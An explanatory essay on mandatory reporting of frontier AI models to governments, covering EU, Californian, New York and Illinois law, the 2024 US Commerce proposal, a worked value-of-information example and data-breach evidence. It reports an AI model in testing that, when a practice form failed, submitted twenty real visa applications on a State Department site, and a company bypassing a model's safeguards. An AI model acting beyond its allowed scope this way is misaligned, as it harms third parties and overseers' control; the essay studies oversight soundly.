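# Mandatory reporting of AI models to government: whether it can make AI safe and secure, and what a reporting regime must specify

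## What AI model reporting is and who requires it today

AI model reporting is when companies that build AI models tell a government what the models can do, how the company tested and protected them, and what has gone wrong with them. Reporting is mandatory when a law or an official order requires it. Such requirements are recent for the most capable models. The United States imposed one by executive order in October 2023 and dropped it fifteen months later. Since then, the European Union's requirements have begun to apply, three American states have passed their own, and the White House has demanded that AI companies disclose incidents immediately. A reporting regime is the set of rules under which a government receives, uses and protects this information, and the receiving office is the body that receives the reports.

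### Models and the companies that build them

An AI model is a computer program whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from instructions written by programmers. Given an input such as a question, it produces an output such as text, code or a command to another program. Most reporting laws concern models that can do many kinds of tasks. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, defines a "foundation model" as one trained on a broad data set, designed for general output and adaptable to many different tasks.

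A model's weights are the numbers, adjusted during training, that determine how it turns inputs into outputs. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough hardware can run the model without the developer's involvement and can retrain it to remove its safeguards. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used in training. Lawmakers use it to decide who must report because a company can estimate it before training ends, when nobody yet knows what the model will be able to do. SB 53 counts compute from the original training run and from any later fine-tuning or other substantial modification.

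A frontier developer is a company that has trained, or started to train, a model whose training compute exceeds a threshold set in law. California, New York and Illinois place the heaviest duties on "large frontier developers", whose revenue also exceeds a set threshold. A business that only uses other companies' models or builds applications on them is not a frontier developer, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

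In red-team testing, people or other models act as attackers and try to make a model do what it should not, so that the developer can find weaknesses before anyone else does. An AI agent is a model connected to tools such as a web browser, so it can carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. Agents can cause trouble before the public uses them. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes how, in 2026, Claude's developer Anthropic told a model it was testing to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. The practice copy failed to load, and the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted it there. It filed twenty visa applications this way, none of which the department processed.

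That happened during a company's own testing, so a regime that covers only released models would miss it. Such a regime would also miss internal deployment, a company's in-house use of its own model, which can begin long before the model is released or happen even if it never is.

### Routine reports and incident reports

A routine report is due on a schedule, or at a set event such as a release, whether or not anything has gone wrong. It describes a model, its tests, its safeguards or its use. An incident report is due within a set time after something goes wrong.

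California requires both periodic risk summaries and incident reports. Large frontier developers must periodically send the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) a summary of any assessment they have made of catastrophic risk from internal deployment. The statute defines catastrophic risk as the risk that a model will contribute to mass casualties or enormous property damage by helping someone make a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by committing a serious crime or cyberattack with no meaningful human supervision, or by evading its developer's or user's control. All frontier developers, not just large ones, must also report "critical safety incidents". The incident form has to cover little more than the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short description, and whether internal use was involved. Members of the public can also file incident reports. The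 Cal OES portal, on its California Cybersecurity Integration Center page, lists incident reports and periodic summaries as separate submissions.

A routine report can contain only what the company thought to look for, while an incident report depends on the company noticing the incident. *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) reports that Anthropic's model submitted visa applications in May and August, but the company did not discover the activity until late September. A duty to report known incidents could not have alerted the government any earlier.

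### Disclosure, licensing and government testing

Reporting to government is distinct from public disclosure, though the two are easy to confuse, partly because the same statutes tend to require both. Under SB 53, incident reports and summaries of internal risk go to officials and are exempt from the state's public records law. A large frontier developer must also publish on its website a framework explaining how it manages catastrophic risk and, with each new frontier model, a transparency report summarising its risk assessments and their results. It may redact trade secrets and details that would endanger security, so long as it keeps the full text.

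A California official who wants to know how a company tested a new model before release will mostly have to rely on what the company publishes on its website, with redactions. By contrast, the EU has a Code of Practice, a voluntary set of guidelines for complying with the AI Act. Companies that sign it agree to give the European Commission's AI Office unredacted access to their safety frameworks and to report the results of their risk assessments to it, according to *Global AI Governance Overview* (Kyrychenko, Mudryi and Chaklosh, 2026).

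Licensing goes further than reporting because a company needs the government's permission to act, and the government can refuse. None of the three state laws requires a licence to train or release a frontier model, though New York's and Illinois's come closest. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* bars a large frontier developer from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state unless it has filed a disclosure statement and paid its share of the receiving office's costs. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) also requires a disclosure statement and a fee. New York's requirement is a form of registration. The statement identifies the company, its addresses, its main owners and its contact people, but contains nothing about what the model can do, and the RAISE Act does not let the office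 reject a filing because a model looks dangerous. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, defends the lighter approach, arguing that mandatory transparency is the right place to start because the technology changes too fast for prescriptive rules to keep up.

In government testing, officials or someone acting for them examine the model instead of relying on the developer's account. They can do this before release, either as a condition of release or by agreement, or afterwards during an investigation. The European Commission can now get access to general-purpose models to evaluate them, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini's notice *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). The American state laws rely on what companies write about themselves. Illinois will add a yearly audit by an independent private auditor hired by the developer.

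### Safe and secure

A reporting regime has to distinguish safety from security, which people often confuse. A model is safe if it does no serious harm, through either malfunction or misuse. In a malfunction the model itself goes wrong, as in the visa case, while misuse is when a person gets the model to help with something harmful, such as an attack on a computer network. A model is secure if nobody can copy or alter its weights without permission. SB 53 covers both. Its findings refer to catastrophic risks from "malicious uses and malfunctions", and a separate item in the required framework covers the protection of unreleased weights against unauthorised modification or transfer by insiders or outsiders.

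A company can do well on safety but badly on security, for example by testing a model carefully but keeping it on poorly guarded servers. Good security also does not stop a model from acting against its instructions. But theft undermines safety, because a thief can remove the safeguards and the developer can no longer watch how people use the stolen copy.

"Security" can also mean the security of other people's computers, and this meaning causes trouble in practice. The State Department reported no breach of its systems, and no outsider had tampered with Anthropic's model, so the visa applications were not a conventional cybersecurity incident for anyone. Hoefer explains that US federal guidance of October 2026 classifies such events as control incidents, in which the AI system is the source of the problem, whereas in a cybersecurity incident a computer system or its information is the target.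 A company that sends its reports only through its cybersecurity team could easily overlook control incidents.

### From the 2023 order to the 2026 demand

President Joe Biden's Executive Order 14110, of 30 October 2023, required companies developing the most powerful AI models to tell the federal government about their training plans, who held the model weights and how the weights were protected, and the results of red-team tests. The order relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives the president powers over industry for national defence. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule to put the reports on a regular schedule, but the proposal never took effect. President Donald Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025 and three days later signed Executive Order 14179, which, according to the law firm Alston & Bird, directs agencies to remove regulatory barriers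 to AI development.

In Europe, by contrast, the AI Act's duties for providers of general-purpose models began to apply on 2 August 2025. The Commission could not investigate, order corrections or impose fines until 2 August 2026, as Soares (2026) reports in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*. Providers have extra obligations if their models may pose "systemic risk", meaning large-scale harm that could spread across the EU market. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* lists loss of control and cyber offence among the risks these providers must address. A proposal of November 2025 would postpone the AI Act's rules for "high-risk" AI systems, but it does not directly affect the Commission's powers over model providers, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually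 Have?*

In the United States, states filled the gap with their own laws. California's governor approved SB 53 on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. The legislature's stated reason was that major developers already published safety frameworks voluntarily, but not all of them reported consistently or fully enough. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it. She signed the final version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026). It closely follows California's law and takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, as Wilson Sonsini records. Most of that law also takes effect on 1 January 2027, but its framework and audit duties begin a year later.

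Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three laws as a de facto national standard, on the grounds that developers of advanced models will operate in those states as well as everywhere else. They will probably become one, but in early December 2026 only California's law was in effect.

On 9 October 2026, the White House's new Super Intelligence Force responded to Anthropic's disclosures by declaring that AI companies must report incidents immediately. It did not say what would happen to a company that didn't. Within days, the task force put a Pentagon official in charge of designing a reporting process, and three federal agencies published voluntary guidance on handling incidents.

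Other countries, including China, Japan and South Korea, also regulate AI. The American and European regimes stood as follows on 6 December 2026.

| Regime | Who reports | To whom | In force on 6 December 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | Providers of general-purpose models, with extra duties where a model poses systemic risk | The European Commission's AI Office | Yes; enforceable since 2 August 2026 |
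| California, SB 53 | Frontier developers (incidents); large frontier developers (also summaries of internal risk) | Governor's Office of Emergency Services | Yes, since 1 January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | As in California | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | No; from 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois, SB 315 | As in California | Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security, with the attorney general | No; mostly from 1 January 2027 |
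| White House demand | All AI companies (incidents) | Federal officials; process still in design in October 2026 | Announced 9 October 2026; no penalty stated |

The states copied one another's definitions almost word for word, but they send the reports to different kinds of agencies. California and Illinois use their emergency management agencies, while New York uses a financial regulator. New York also gave its regulator broad power to write further rules, a power California's office lacks.

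### What a duty to report leaves open

A law can oblige a company to send in a report and still leave three things unsettled.

*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Carnegie Endowment, gives one explanation of how reporting under SB 53 lowers risk. Lawmakers risk entrenching bad policy if they act too early and leaving the public exposed if they wait, so the law has companies disclose evidence about their risk practices and lets government bodies check it. On this account, most of the benefit comes later, through better-informed policy. It is less clear how a report would help with a dangerous model that is already running.

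New York's office must review incident reports from developers, may share them with other agencies, and must produce an annual summary with the companies' names removed. The Act does not require the office to investigate an incident, warn other developers or seek a fix.

The information in these reports could be misused. A candid report describes what failed and what the engineers knew at the time. Hoefer observes that this is as useful to a plaintiff or prosecutor as to someone trying to prevent the next failure, and a description of weak safeguards would also be useful to a thief. New York exempts the reports from its freedom-of-information law and restricts which staff may see reports on internal use. But the office may forward reports to other government bodies at its discretion, and the Act does not limit what those bodies may use them for.

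## Deciding what the reports are for

A report lowers risk only if somebody acts differently because of it. That person may be the official who reads it, someone the official tells, or an employee of the company that has to write it. Lawmakers need to decide early whom they have in mind, because different readers need different reports. An official who may have to halt a release next week needs a few test results quickly, while one drafting next year's law can wait months but needs comparable reports from many companies.

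*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) gives reporting three goals: to make people aware of the risks, to push developers towards better safety practice, and to give policymakers enough information to respond. Dividing these goals by who has to act gives six ways a report could lower risk.

### Who could act on a report

The government can use reports most directly to stop a release or set conditions on it. Suppose a developer reports that its model helped testers plan the production of a dangerous virus. An official could order the company to hold the model back until its safeguards improve. For this to work, the report has to arrive before the release, and the official needs the expertise to judge it and the legal power to delay the release. Officials and companies also need to agree in advance on how bad a result has to be for the government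 to step in.

In June 2026 the US government stopped a release without some of this in place. Anthropic had told officials several times that it would release Claude Fable 5, a general-use version of its model Mythos 5, on 9 June. They did not object, according to a source close to the company in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). Two days later Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, gave officials a report on how it had bypassed the model's safeguards. By the following evening the Commerce Department had used export controls to bar Anthropic from distributing either model to foreign nationals. Anthropic had 90 minutes to withdraw its newest model, according to a source in Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026), and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that the bypass was narrow. The department lifted the restrictions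 on 30 June after a review, according to Miller's *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026).

The government took no action when notified of a planned release, but acted within a day on a specific finding. That finding came from another company and did not result from any reporting duty. Government and industry also had not agreed on how severe a jailbreak must be to justify intervention. One source in Axios' *Inside the alternative playbook to AI regulation* (2026) thought a shared scale might have made the export controls unnecessary. President Biden's order had required companies to share test results of this kind, though nobody knows whether Anthropic's own tests would have revealed the bypass Amazon found. The Trump administration has since drawn up a framework for reviewing models, but had not published it by mid-October. According to Conner's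 *The Many Open Questions* (2026), outsiders could not establish, among other things, which models the framework covers.

A government with no power over the developer can still warn the people at risk. If a model turns out to be good at finding flaws in a common type of industrial software, the firms that use it can patch the software or watch it more closely. The office receiving the reports has to know who those firms are, reach them quickly, and give them enough detail to act on without showing attackers how to exploit the flaws. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, suggested in its *Response to BIS RFC on Establishment of Reporting Requirements* that the office act as a clearing house, sorting incoming reports and sending the safety-critical ones to the bodies that can use them. It could tag groups of reports on one issue for particular recipients, so that officials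 would not have to decide each time where to send them.

Other developers can learn from a failure too. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, point out that people can often reuse a jailbreak of one language model on many others, so a company that hears of a competitor's problem may find the same problem in its own models. Developers who test agents on practice copies of websites can learn from Anthropic's visa applications to check what the agent does when the copy fails to load. But competitors need the lesson in technical detail, which companies guard. Kolt and colleagues propose that only the government see how a company built its model. Incident reports shared with other developers would describe the hazardous use but leave out the model's architecture, data and training methods. Only developers that contribute reports would receive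 any, which would give companies a reason to take part and stop others from benefiting without contributing.

A duty to report may also make a developer examine its own model more closely, even if no official reads the report, because a company that must describe its tests has to run some. Kolt and colleagues expect that a duty to report safety evaluations could deter developers from speeding up at the expense of safety. The questions have to be specific, because a company can answer a vague one without doing any work. If Anthropic had been asked how it searches its own records for actions that nobody instructed, it might have found the visa applications before late September. But Kolt and colleagues also warn that some developers may test less rigorously if they must disclose what they find, because the results could damage their reputation or help someone sue them. Lawmakers can reduce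 that temptation by requiring companies to run the tests, or to list the ones they chose not to run.

Over several years, legislatures can use the reports as evidence for later laws, because they can see which failures recur and which safeguards work. For this, the reports have to be comparable between companies and from year to year, and someone has to analyse them. Kolt and colleagues cite the early drafts of the EU's AI Act, which did not address general-purpose models at all, as an example of what happens without such information.

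Finally, the state can use reports to prepare its defences. If they show that models will soon make a certain kind of attack easier, the government can strengthen its own networks or buy medical supplies before the ability spreads. Those defences would work whichever model an attacker used, including one from a developer that reports to nobody. They take time to build, so officials need to hear about a capability well before it is common. Palisade Research's *Response to DOC proposed AI reporting* therefore asks the US government to require forecasts as well as test results. Companies would estimate when they or others would develop models with particular security-relevant capabilities, and would also fill in a summary form that a non-expert could follow. The summary matters because the people who buy vaccines or run power stations mostly don't work in AI.

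One regime can serve several of these purposes, but they conflict. Engineers who know a report may delay their release have a reason to play down what they found, which makes the report less useful to other developers. The purposes also need different recipients. Kolt and colleagues want any government recipient to be able to keep secrets, understand what it reads, respond with adequate resources and legal authority, and act impartially. They doubt one body will suit every kind of information, and suggest that cybersecurity and biosecurity agencies might be better recipients in their fields.

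### What a report is worth

Information has value when it can change a decision. Its value is how much better the decision turns out with the information than without it.

In an invented example, a company is about to release a model that has a 2% chance of containing a serious flaw. Releasing it with the flaw would cause a loss of 1,000 units. Delaying the release would lose 30 units but give the engineers time to remove any flaw. With no further information, releasing is the better choice, because its average loss is 2% of 1,000, or 20 units, which is less than the 30 lost by delaying.

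Now suppose the company must first report its test results to an official, who may delay the release. The report flags 80% of flawed models and wrongly flags 5% of sound ones. The official therefore delays 2% × 80% = 1.6% of releases correctly and 98% × 5% = 4.9% by mistake. Together these are 6.5% of releases, and the average loss from delay is 0.065 × 30 = 1.95 units. The report misses a flaw in another 0.4% of releases, which adds an average loss of 0.004 × 1,000 = 4 units. The total is 5.95 units instead of 20, so the report is worth 14.05 units.

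| Invented case | Chance of delay | Cost of delays | Cost of missed flaws | Expected loss | Value of the report |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No report; company releases | 0% | 0 | 20 | 20 | – |
| Report catches 80% of flaws | 6.5% | 1.95 | 4 | 5.95 | 14.05 |
| Developers conceal; report catches 20% | 5.3% | 1.59 | 16 | 17.59 | 2.41 |
| Report catches 80%, but nobody may delay | 0% | 0 | 20 | 20 | 0 |

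The official is right to delay after an alarm even though three alarms in four are false. After an alarm, the chance of a flaw rises from 2% to about 25%, so releasing the model would cause an average loss of about 246 units, compared with 30 for the delay. If there is no alarm, the chance of a flaw falls to about 0.4%, and the official should allow the release.

Concealment destroys most of this value. If developers hide so much that the report catches only 20% of flaws, the expected loss is 17.59 units and the report is worth 2.41. Below a catch rate of about 8%, an alarm would be such weak evidence that the official should ignore it, and the report would be worth nothing. False alarms matter much less with these numbers. If the report still caught 80% of flaws, doubling the false alarms to 10% of sound models would add only 1.47 units to the expected loss.

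If nobody is allowed to delay the release, the report cannot affect that decision, and the expected loss goes back to 20 however accurate the report is. The report could still be useful in another way, for instance as a warning to people who can protect themselves.

The developer ran the tests, so it could delay the release itself, but whether it does will depend on who bears the damage. Suppose the company would bear only 100 of the 1,000 units and other people the rest. After an alarm, the company would lose about 25 units on average by releasing the model and 30 by delaying it, so it would release, while an official who counted everyone's losses would delay. Reporting to government is therefore most useful where the official and the company would choose differently, and adds little where the company would have delayed anyway.

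Writing and reading reports also costs money. If the cost were 5 units per model in this example, the duty would be well worth having with candid developers but a waste of money with secretive ones. Nobody has figures like these for a real model, but a lawmaker can still ask what decision a report would inform, who would make it, and whether that person would be free to choose.

### The Commerce Department's proposal of 2024

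The US Commerce Department tried to create a routine reporting duty for frontier models in 2024. On 26 January its Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls and surveys the defence industry, began a mandatory survey of companies it had identified as developing, or planning to develop, "dual-use foundation models". These are large general-purpose models that perform very well at tasks posing a serious risk to security, or that someone could easily modify to do so. In September the bureau proposed a rule that would have made this one-off survey a quarterly requirement (Federal Register, 2024).

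Under the proposal, a company above a threshold of training compute or computing hardware would email the bureau every quarter to list the relevant activities it planned for the next six months. The bureau would reply with questions, and the company would have 30 days to answer. It would have 14 days to correct an incomplete answer and seven to clarify an unclear one. A company that no longer had anything to report would confirm this for seven quarters in a row, and then would not have to report again unless it resumed relevant activities.

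The questions had to cover the training plans, model weights and red-team results listed in Biden's order, including how the company protected training from sophisticated attackers and what it had done to improve those results. They also had to cover any other information on safety and reliability or risks to national security, and the bureau could add topics.

The bureau estimated that all this would take companies a total of 5,000 hours a year. It thought that between zero and 15 companies met the thresholds, all of them well-resourced technology firms. It also thought that all or virtually all models then in use fell below the compute threshold. Divided among 15 companies, 5,000 hours is about 333 hours each, or roughly two months of one person's work. The bureau did not estimate how long its own staff would need to read the answers.

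It gave four reasons for wanting the information.

| What the bureau wanted to know | What it would use the answers to decide |
|---|---|
| How many US companies were developing such models or had the hardware to do so, and what the models were like | Whether to stimulate development, or support particular types of model, so that the defence industry would have them |
| How companies trained models to respond to different inputs, and how they tested safety and reliability | How far the defence industry could use the models, and whether it needed help to make safe and reliable products |
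| How companies protected their models from cyberattack | Which models were secure enough for defence products, and whether those products needed to be more secure |
| What dangerous capabilities companies had found, including help with biological weapons, finding software vulnerabilities, and self-replication | Whether to invest in the defence industry, both to secure reliable AI and to counter these capabilities or prevent theft and misuse |

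Most of these reasons concern supplying the defence industry with dependable AI. "Safety" in the second row mainly means that a military product containing a model will not malfunction and injure someone. Only the last row deals with what hostile groups might do with a model, and even there the decision is about investment in the defence industry.

Whether the reports improve safety depends on what the government later decides to do with them. The bureau wrote that the answers would help officials determine "whether action is needed", but did not say what the action might be or which test results would warrant it. The proposed text sets out no steps after the company has answered. It gives nobody the power to delay a release and requires nobody to warn other companies. This is the case in the invented example where the company releases the model despite the alarm.

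The bureau had a legal reason to write about defence supply, because the Defense Production Act lets the government collect information on whether American industry can support national defence. Officials described broader aims elsewhere. In January 2024 Ben Buchanan, the White House special adviser on AI, told an interviewer that the government wanted "to know AI systems are safe before they're released to the public", according to the trade magazine Carrier Management (2024). The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers* (2024) called the information "vital for ensuring these technologies meet stringent standards for safety and reliability", but the proposal contained no such standards. Quarterly reporting was also poorly suited to Buchanan's aim, since a company could finish testing a model and release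 it between two reporting dates.

The reports could easily have informed decisions about what to restrict from export to China. Mondaq's legal analysis *Commerce prepares for an AI warfare future with quarterly reports* noted that the government would get advance notice of activities it might want to restrict. The bureau already ran the export controls, and the Commerce Department used controls of this kind against Anthropic's models two years later. But the bureau did not list export restrictions among its reasons for requiring reports, so a company relying on the proposal alone would have had an incomplete idea of how its answers might be used.

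Little is known about what happened to the survey answers. In October 2024 the Commerce Department's *Commerce Marks One-Year Anniversary of Historic Biden-Harris Administration Executive Order on AI* confirmed that companies had reported red-team results, training plans and large computing clusters, but it did not mention any decision based on this information. It also described a pre-release test of a new model by the department's AI Safety Institute, but the institute got access through agreements with developers, not through the survey. The bureau described the survey as a pilot, and the quarterly reports never began. The survey shows that the government could get companies to answer, but there is no public evidence that their answers made any model safer.

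### The dispute over the proposal

The bureau asked for public comments by October 2024. Americans for Prosperity Foundation (2024), which campaigns against the government's use of emergency powers, wanted the bureau to withdraw the rule. It argued that the Defense Production Act is an emergency law and that AI is not an emergency. It also objected that the rule would add red tape, put companies' proprietary information at risk, and impose a duty with no end date. It wanted the government to collaborate with companies instead.

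The reporting duty would have lasted only as long as a company kept working at a very large scale, plus seven short confirmations, and the Act requires the government to keep the answers confidential. Two months of one employee's time is not much for a company that can afford such a model. The objection to the legal basis is stronger. Even the Center for AI Policy's *Comment on BIS Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced AI Models* (2024), which supported the rule, urged Congress to authorise the reports explicitly. The evidence from 2026 on collaboration is mixed. The Trump administration calls its arrangements voluntary, but Axios describes companies under heavy pressure to cooperate, negotiating with several agencies that sometimes disagree with each other. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, nevertheless found the process "very productive".

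The Center for Data Innovation, part of a technology policy think tank, agreed that the government would benefit from knowing more about the industry's capabilities and weaknesses. In its *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security's Proposed Rule*, the center objected to using compute to decide who reports, and to the burden on open-source projects. These projects may have many informal contributors in several countries and no clear owner, so it's hard to say who should report on "ownership and possession" of the weights.

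Few informal groups could pay for training on the scale the bureau had in mind, so this burden would seldom have arisen. Still, the comment exposes a problem with the question. Asking who holds the weights, and how well they guard them, helps officials prevent theft, but not once the developer has published the weights. For an open model, officials would need to know what it can do, and they would need to know before publication, because nobody can recall the copies afterwards.

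The Software & Information Industry Association (SIIA, 2024), which represents nearly 400 companies, accepted that the bureau had a role but wanted reports once or twice a year. It said that in its members' experience quarterly reporting took considerably longer than 333 hours. It also worried that the bureau would collect so much that the information would lose value, and asked it to demand only what was narrowly relevant to national defence. Both SIIA and the Center for AI Policy objected to sending such sensitive material by email. The Center, which supported the quarterly schedule, suggested an encrypted file-sharing platform.

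The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation concerned with large-scale risks from technology, wanted the bureau to collect far more. Chaudhry (2024), in *Input on Federal AI Reporting Requirements*, asked on its behalf for the raw data from red-team tests, including anomalous results, and for anonymised profiles of the testers. In his hypothetical example, 100 biologists try to get a model to help them make a biological weapon. On average the model makes them 10% more capable than other methods would, but ten of them find a way to get 20%. A company that reported only the average would hide the 20% gain, which matters more because one successful attack could be catastrophic. The profiles would show whether the testers knew enough to find such a result, and whether they had a financial interest in not finding it.

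The bureau could not satisfy both SIIA and the institute, and the choice between them depends on what it wanted the reports for. If it only wanted to know whether the defence industry would have enough reliable models, yearly averages might have been enough, and SIIA was right that more detail would get in the way. If it wanted to judge whether a model's safeguards could keep a terrorist from getting help, it needed the extreme results that Chaudhry asked for. The bureau's stated reasons mostly support SIIA, but Buchanan's aim of knowing that models are safe before release supports the institute.

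Timing caused a similar disagreement. Chaudhry wanted companies to report unforeseen behaviour within a week of discovering it, because important developments can happen within days. IAPS asked for reports outside the quarterly schedule for the same reason. It also asked for a voluntary reporting channel for company staff and third parties. Amazon's warning about Fable was a third-party report of this kind, and Amazon had to deliver it by calling administration officials at night. But faster reports are useful only if the office receiving them can respond quickly. The bureau's procedure allowed companies 30 days to answer its questions, which suits routine data collection better than urgent warnings.

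Supporters of the rule did not think reporting would be enough. The Center for AI Policy expected the reports to show whether innovation was meeting military needs and whether companies tested their models before release. But it warned that reporting would not guarantee responsible behaviour, because companies still had commercial reasons to rush. It thought only required safety measures or clearer legal liability would change those incentives. It also sensibly advised the bureau to meet regularly with the Pentagon's AI office, since otherwise the bureau would be gathering information for the military without asking what it needed to know.

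### California's case for "trust but verify"

California gave a fuller account of why a government should want reports. In September 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, an earlier and stricter AI safety bill, and asked three research leaders at Stanford, Berkeley and the Carnegie Endowment for advice. In June 2025, three months before Newsom signed SB 53, they published the report by Bommasani and colleagues, which does not argue for or against any particular bill.

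Its central idea is "trust but verify". Developers know more about their models than anyone else does, so the state should use that knowledge. They also have a commercial interest in how the results look, so someone independent should be able to check them. Bommasani and colleagues give the example of the oil company ExxonMobil, whose researchers modelled future global warming with an accuracy of 63% to 83% while the company publicly treated such projections as speculative. Policymakers had to act without evidence that the industry already had, and that an independent assessment might have given them.

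Bommasani and colleagues see three uses for such information in government. Officials who buy AI systems need to know what they are getting. Policymakers can find out whether developers' existing safety practices are adequate or new rules are necessary. Enforcement agencies can direct their limited resources at the companies that seem to need attention. These uses are about making better decisions over time and do not include stopping a dangerous release.

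Bommasani and colleagues also recommend incident reporting, which they call adverse event reporting. Regulators can learn about harms they had not thought to ask about, and costs stay down because a company has to write a report only when something has happened. They add that existing agencies may already have the power to deal with much of what the reports reveal. If a model were helping criminals to defraud bank customers, for instance, the office that received the report could pass it to a financial regulator, which would not need a new AI law to respond. The 2024 federal proposal did not describe how reports would reach an agency with the power to act.

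They write that transparency is "often insufficient" without some means of verification, and that developers alone do not understand their models' risks well enough for their reports to be the only evidence. They also respond to the criticism that governments may collect disclosures and change nothing, which some scholars call "transparency washing". They propose publishing more, so that journalists and researchers can also apply pressure, and that the government have a concrete plan for analysing what it receives and basing decisions on it.

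So far, California has trusted companies' reports more than it has verified them, since SB 53 requires no independent audit. A company that tests its model poorly but in good faith can comply with the law and still give officials the wrong idea of the model.

The other weakness of collecting reports as evidence for later laws is that it is slow. Bommasani and colleagues note that Volvo introduced the modern seat belt in 1959, but the US government did not require seat belts in new cars until 1968. They think society has only a fraction of that time to settle its rules for AI. A state that collects reports for this purpose therefore needs analysts working on them from the first year, and a legislature that expects to hear from those analysts.

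## What mandatory reporting has achieved in other industries

Banks, airlines, drug makers and chemical plants have reported to governments for decades, but it is hard to show that their reports made anyone safer. The number of recorded incidents is a poor measure of safety because compulsory reporting itself changes that number. When American states began requiring companies to disclose data breaches, the number of known breaches rose because companies could no longer hide them. To test whether a reporting requirement reduces harm, researchers need a measure of harm that does not come from the reports and a comparison, such as places without the requirement. Data-breach laws come closest to meeting both conditions, but researchers still disagree about whether those laws work.

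### Data-breach laws

A data breach is the loss or theft of personal information, such as names and Social Security numbers, which criminals can use to open accounts in other people's names. In 2003, California became the first state to require companies to tell people when their data had been breached, and by 2018 all fifty states had such a law. Some states also require companies to tell a state regulator, usually the attorney general. Because the laws took effect in different years, researchers can compare states that had one with states that did not yet have one.

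Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti (2011), in *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?*, did this with the complaints that identity theft victims made to the Federal Trade Commission. They had 800 observations, one for each state in each half-year from 2002 to 2009. Their model controlled for lasting differences between states, national trends, and other influences such as income, unemployment and other kinds of fraud. In the published version, they estimated that the laws reduced identity theft by 6.1% on average. An earlier version gave 5.7%, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.7% to 9.8%. When they used thefts per 100,000 people instead of proportional changes, the effect shrank to about 4.1% and was only marginally significant.

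Complaints still rose nationally, from 54 per 100,000 people in 2002 to 87 in 2009, so the laws at best slowed the increase. Romanosky and colleagues also found no sign that states with a lot of identity theft had passed laws sooner, which would have distorted the comparison.

The laws could have worked in two ways. People who hear about a breach can freeze their credit or close accounts, and companies that must announce a breach have a reason to prevent the next one. The data could not separate the two effects, but neither consumers nor companies seem to have done very much. After a breach at the data broker ChoicePoint, fewer than 10% of 163,000 people took up free credit monitoring. The retailer TJ Maxx reported costs of $178 million from a breach involving more than 47 million customer records, yet a year later its quarterly profits were up 47%. The laws could also address only part of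 the problem, since one survey traced only 35% of identity fraud to information that businesses controlled.

Kesari (2024), in *Do Data Breach Notification Laws Work?*, used about twenty years of the same complaints to estimate the effects of individual provisions. Kesari compared each state that adopted a provision with a weighted mix of states without it, choosing the weights so that the mix matched that state's complaints before adoption as closely as possible. The estimated effect is the difference in complaints between the state and the mix after adoption.

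| Provision | Estimated change in identity-theft complaints |
|---|---|
| Any breach notification law | −5.55% |
| Company must notify a state regulator | −9.58% |
| Company must notify credit reporting agencies | −7.71% |
| Fixed time limit for notification | −9.32% |
| Consumers may sue | −3.40% |
| Duty covers encrypted data if the thief also got the key | −11.46% |
| No exemption for breaches the company judges low-risk | +4.91% |

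The estimate for notifying a regulator is the closest thing to direct evidence for reporting AI models to government. Kesari concludes that it helps to inform someone with more expertise and resources than the average consumer. The method cannot show what the regulators did with the notices. They may have investigated companies and recovered money for victims, or companies may have become more careful because they expected an investigation.

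The largest fall came from closing a loophole. Many states exempted encrypted data without saying whether the exemption still applied if the thief also took the encryption key, which makes the encryption useless. The wording of a definition may therefore have mattered more than whether consumers could sue.

Complaints went up, however, in states that made companies report breaches they considered low-risk. Kesari had reason to expect a decrease, because such a rule stops companies from excusing themselves from reporting. Kesari found no strong evidence that the extra notices prompted more people to complain without any increase in theft. Another possibility, which Romanosky and colleagues mention, is that people stop paying attention when they receive too many notices. That might be less of a problem for officials whose job is to read reports, though they can run out of time.

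These estimates are less precise than their decimals suggest, because only a fraction of victims complain and the data cover few years before the earliest laws. The estimate for time limits is the least reliable, because the comparison states tracked the adopting states least closely before the change. If a state tightened several provisions at once, the effect of the whole package could be attributed to each one.

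Vaaler and Greenwood (2023), in *Do US State Breach Notification Laws Decrease Firm Data Breaches?*, found no systematic evidence that the laws reduced breaches. Romanosky and colleagues had warned against counting breaches, because a law could prevent some and bring others to light, leaving the total unchanged. But Vaaler and Greenwood also found no later fall in the misuse of data after breaches, which that warning doesn't explain as easily. *Sound and Fury, Signifying Nothing?* (2024) calls the laws' effectiveness "far from settled". A small benefit seems more likely than none, because two different methods found one, but both relied on the same complaints database and would share any flaw in it.

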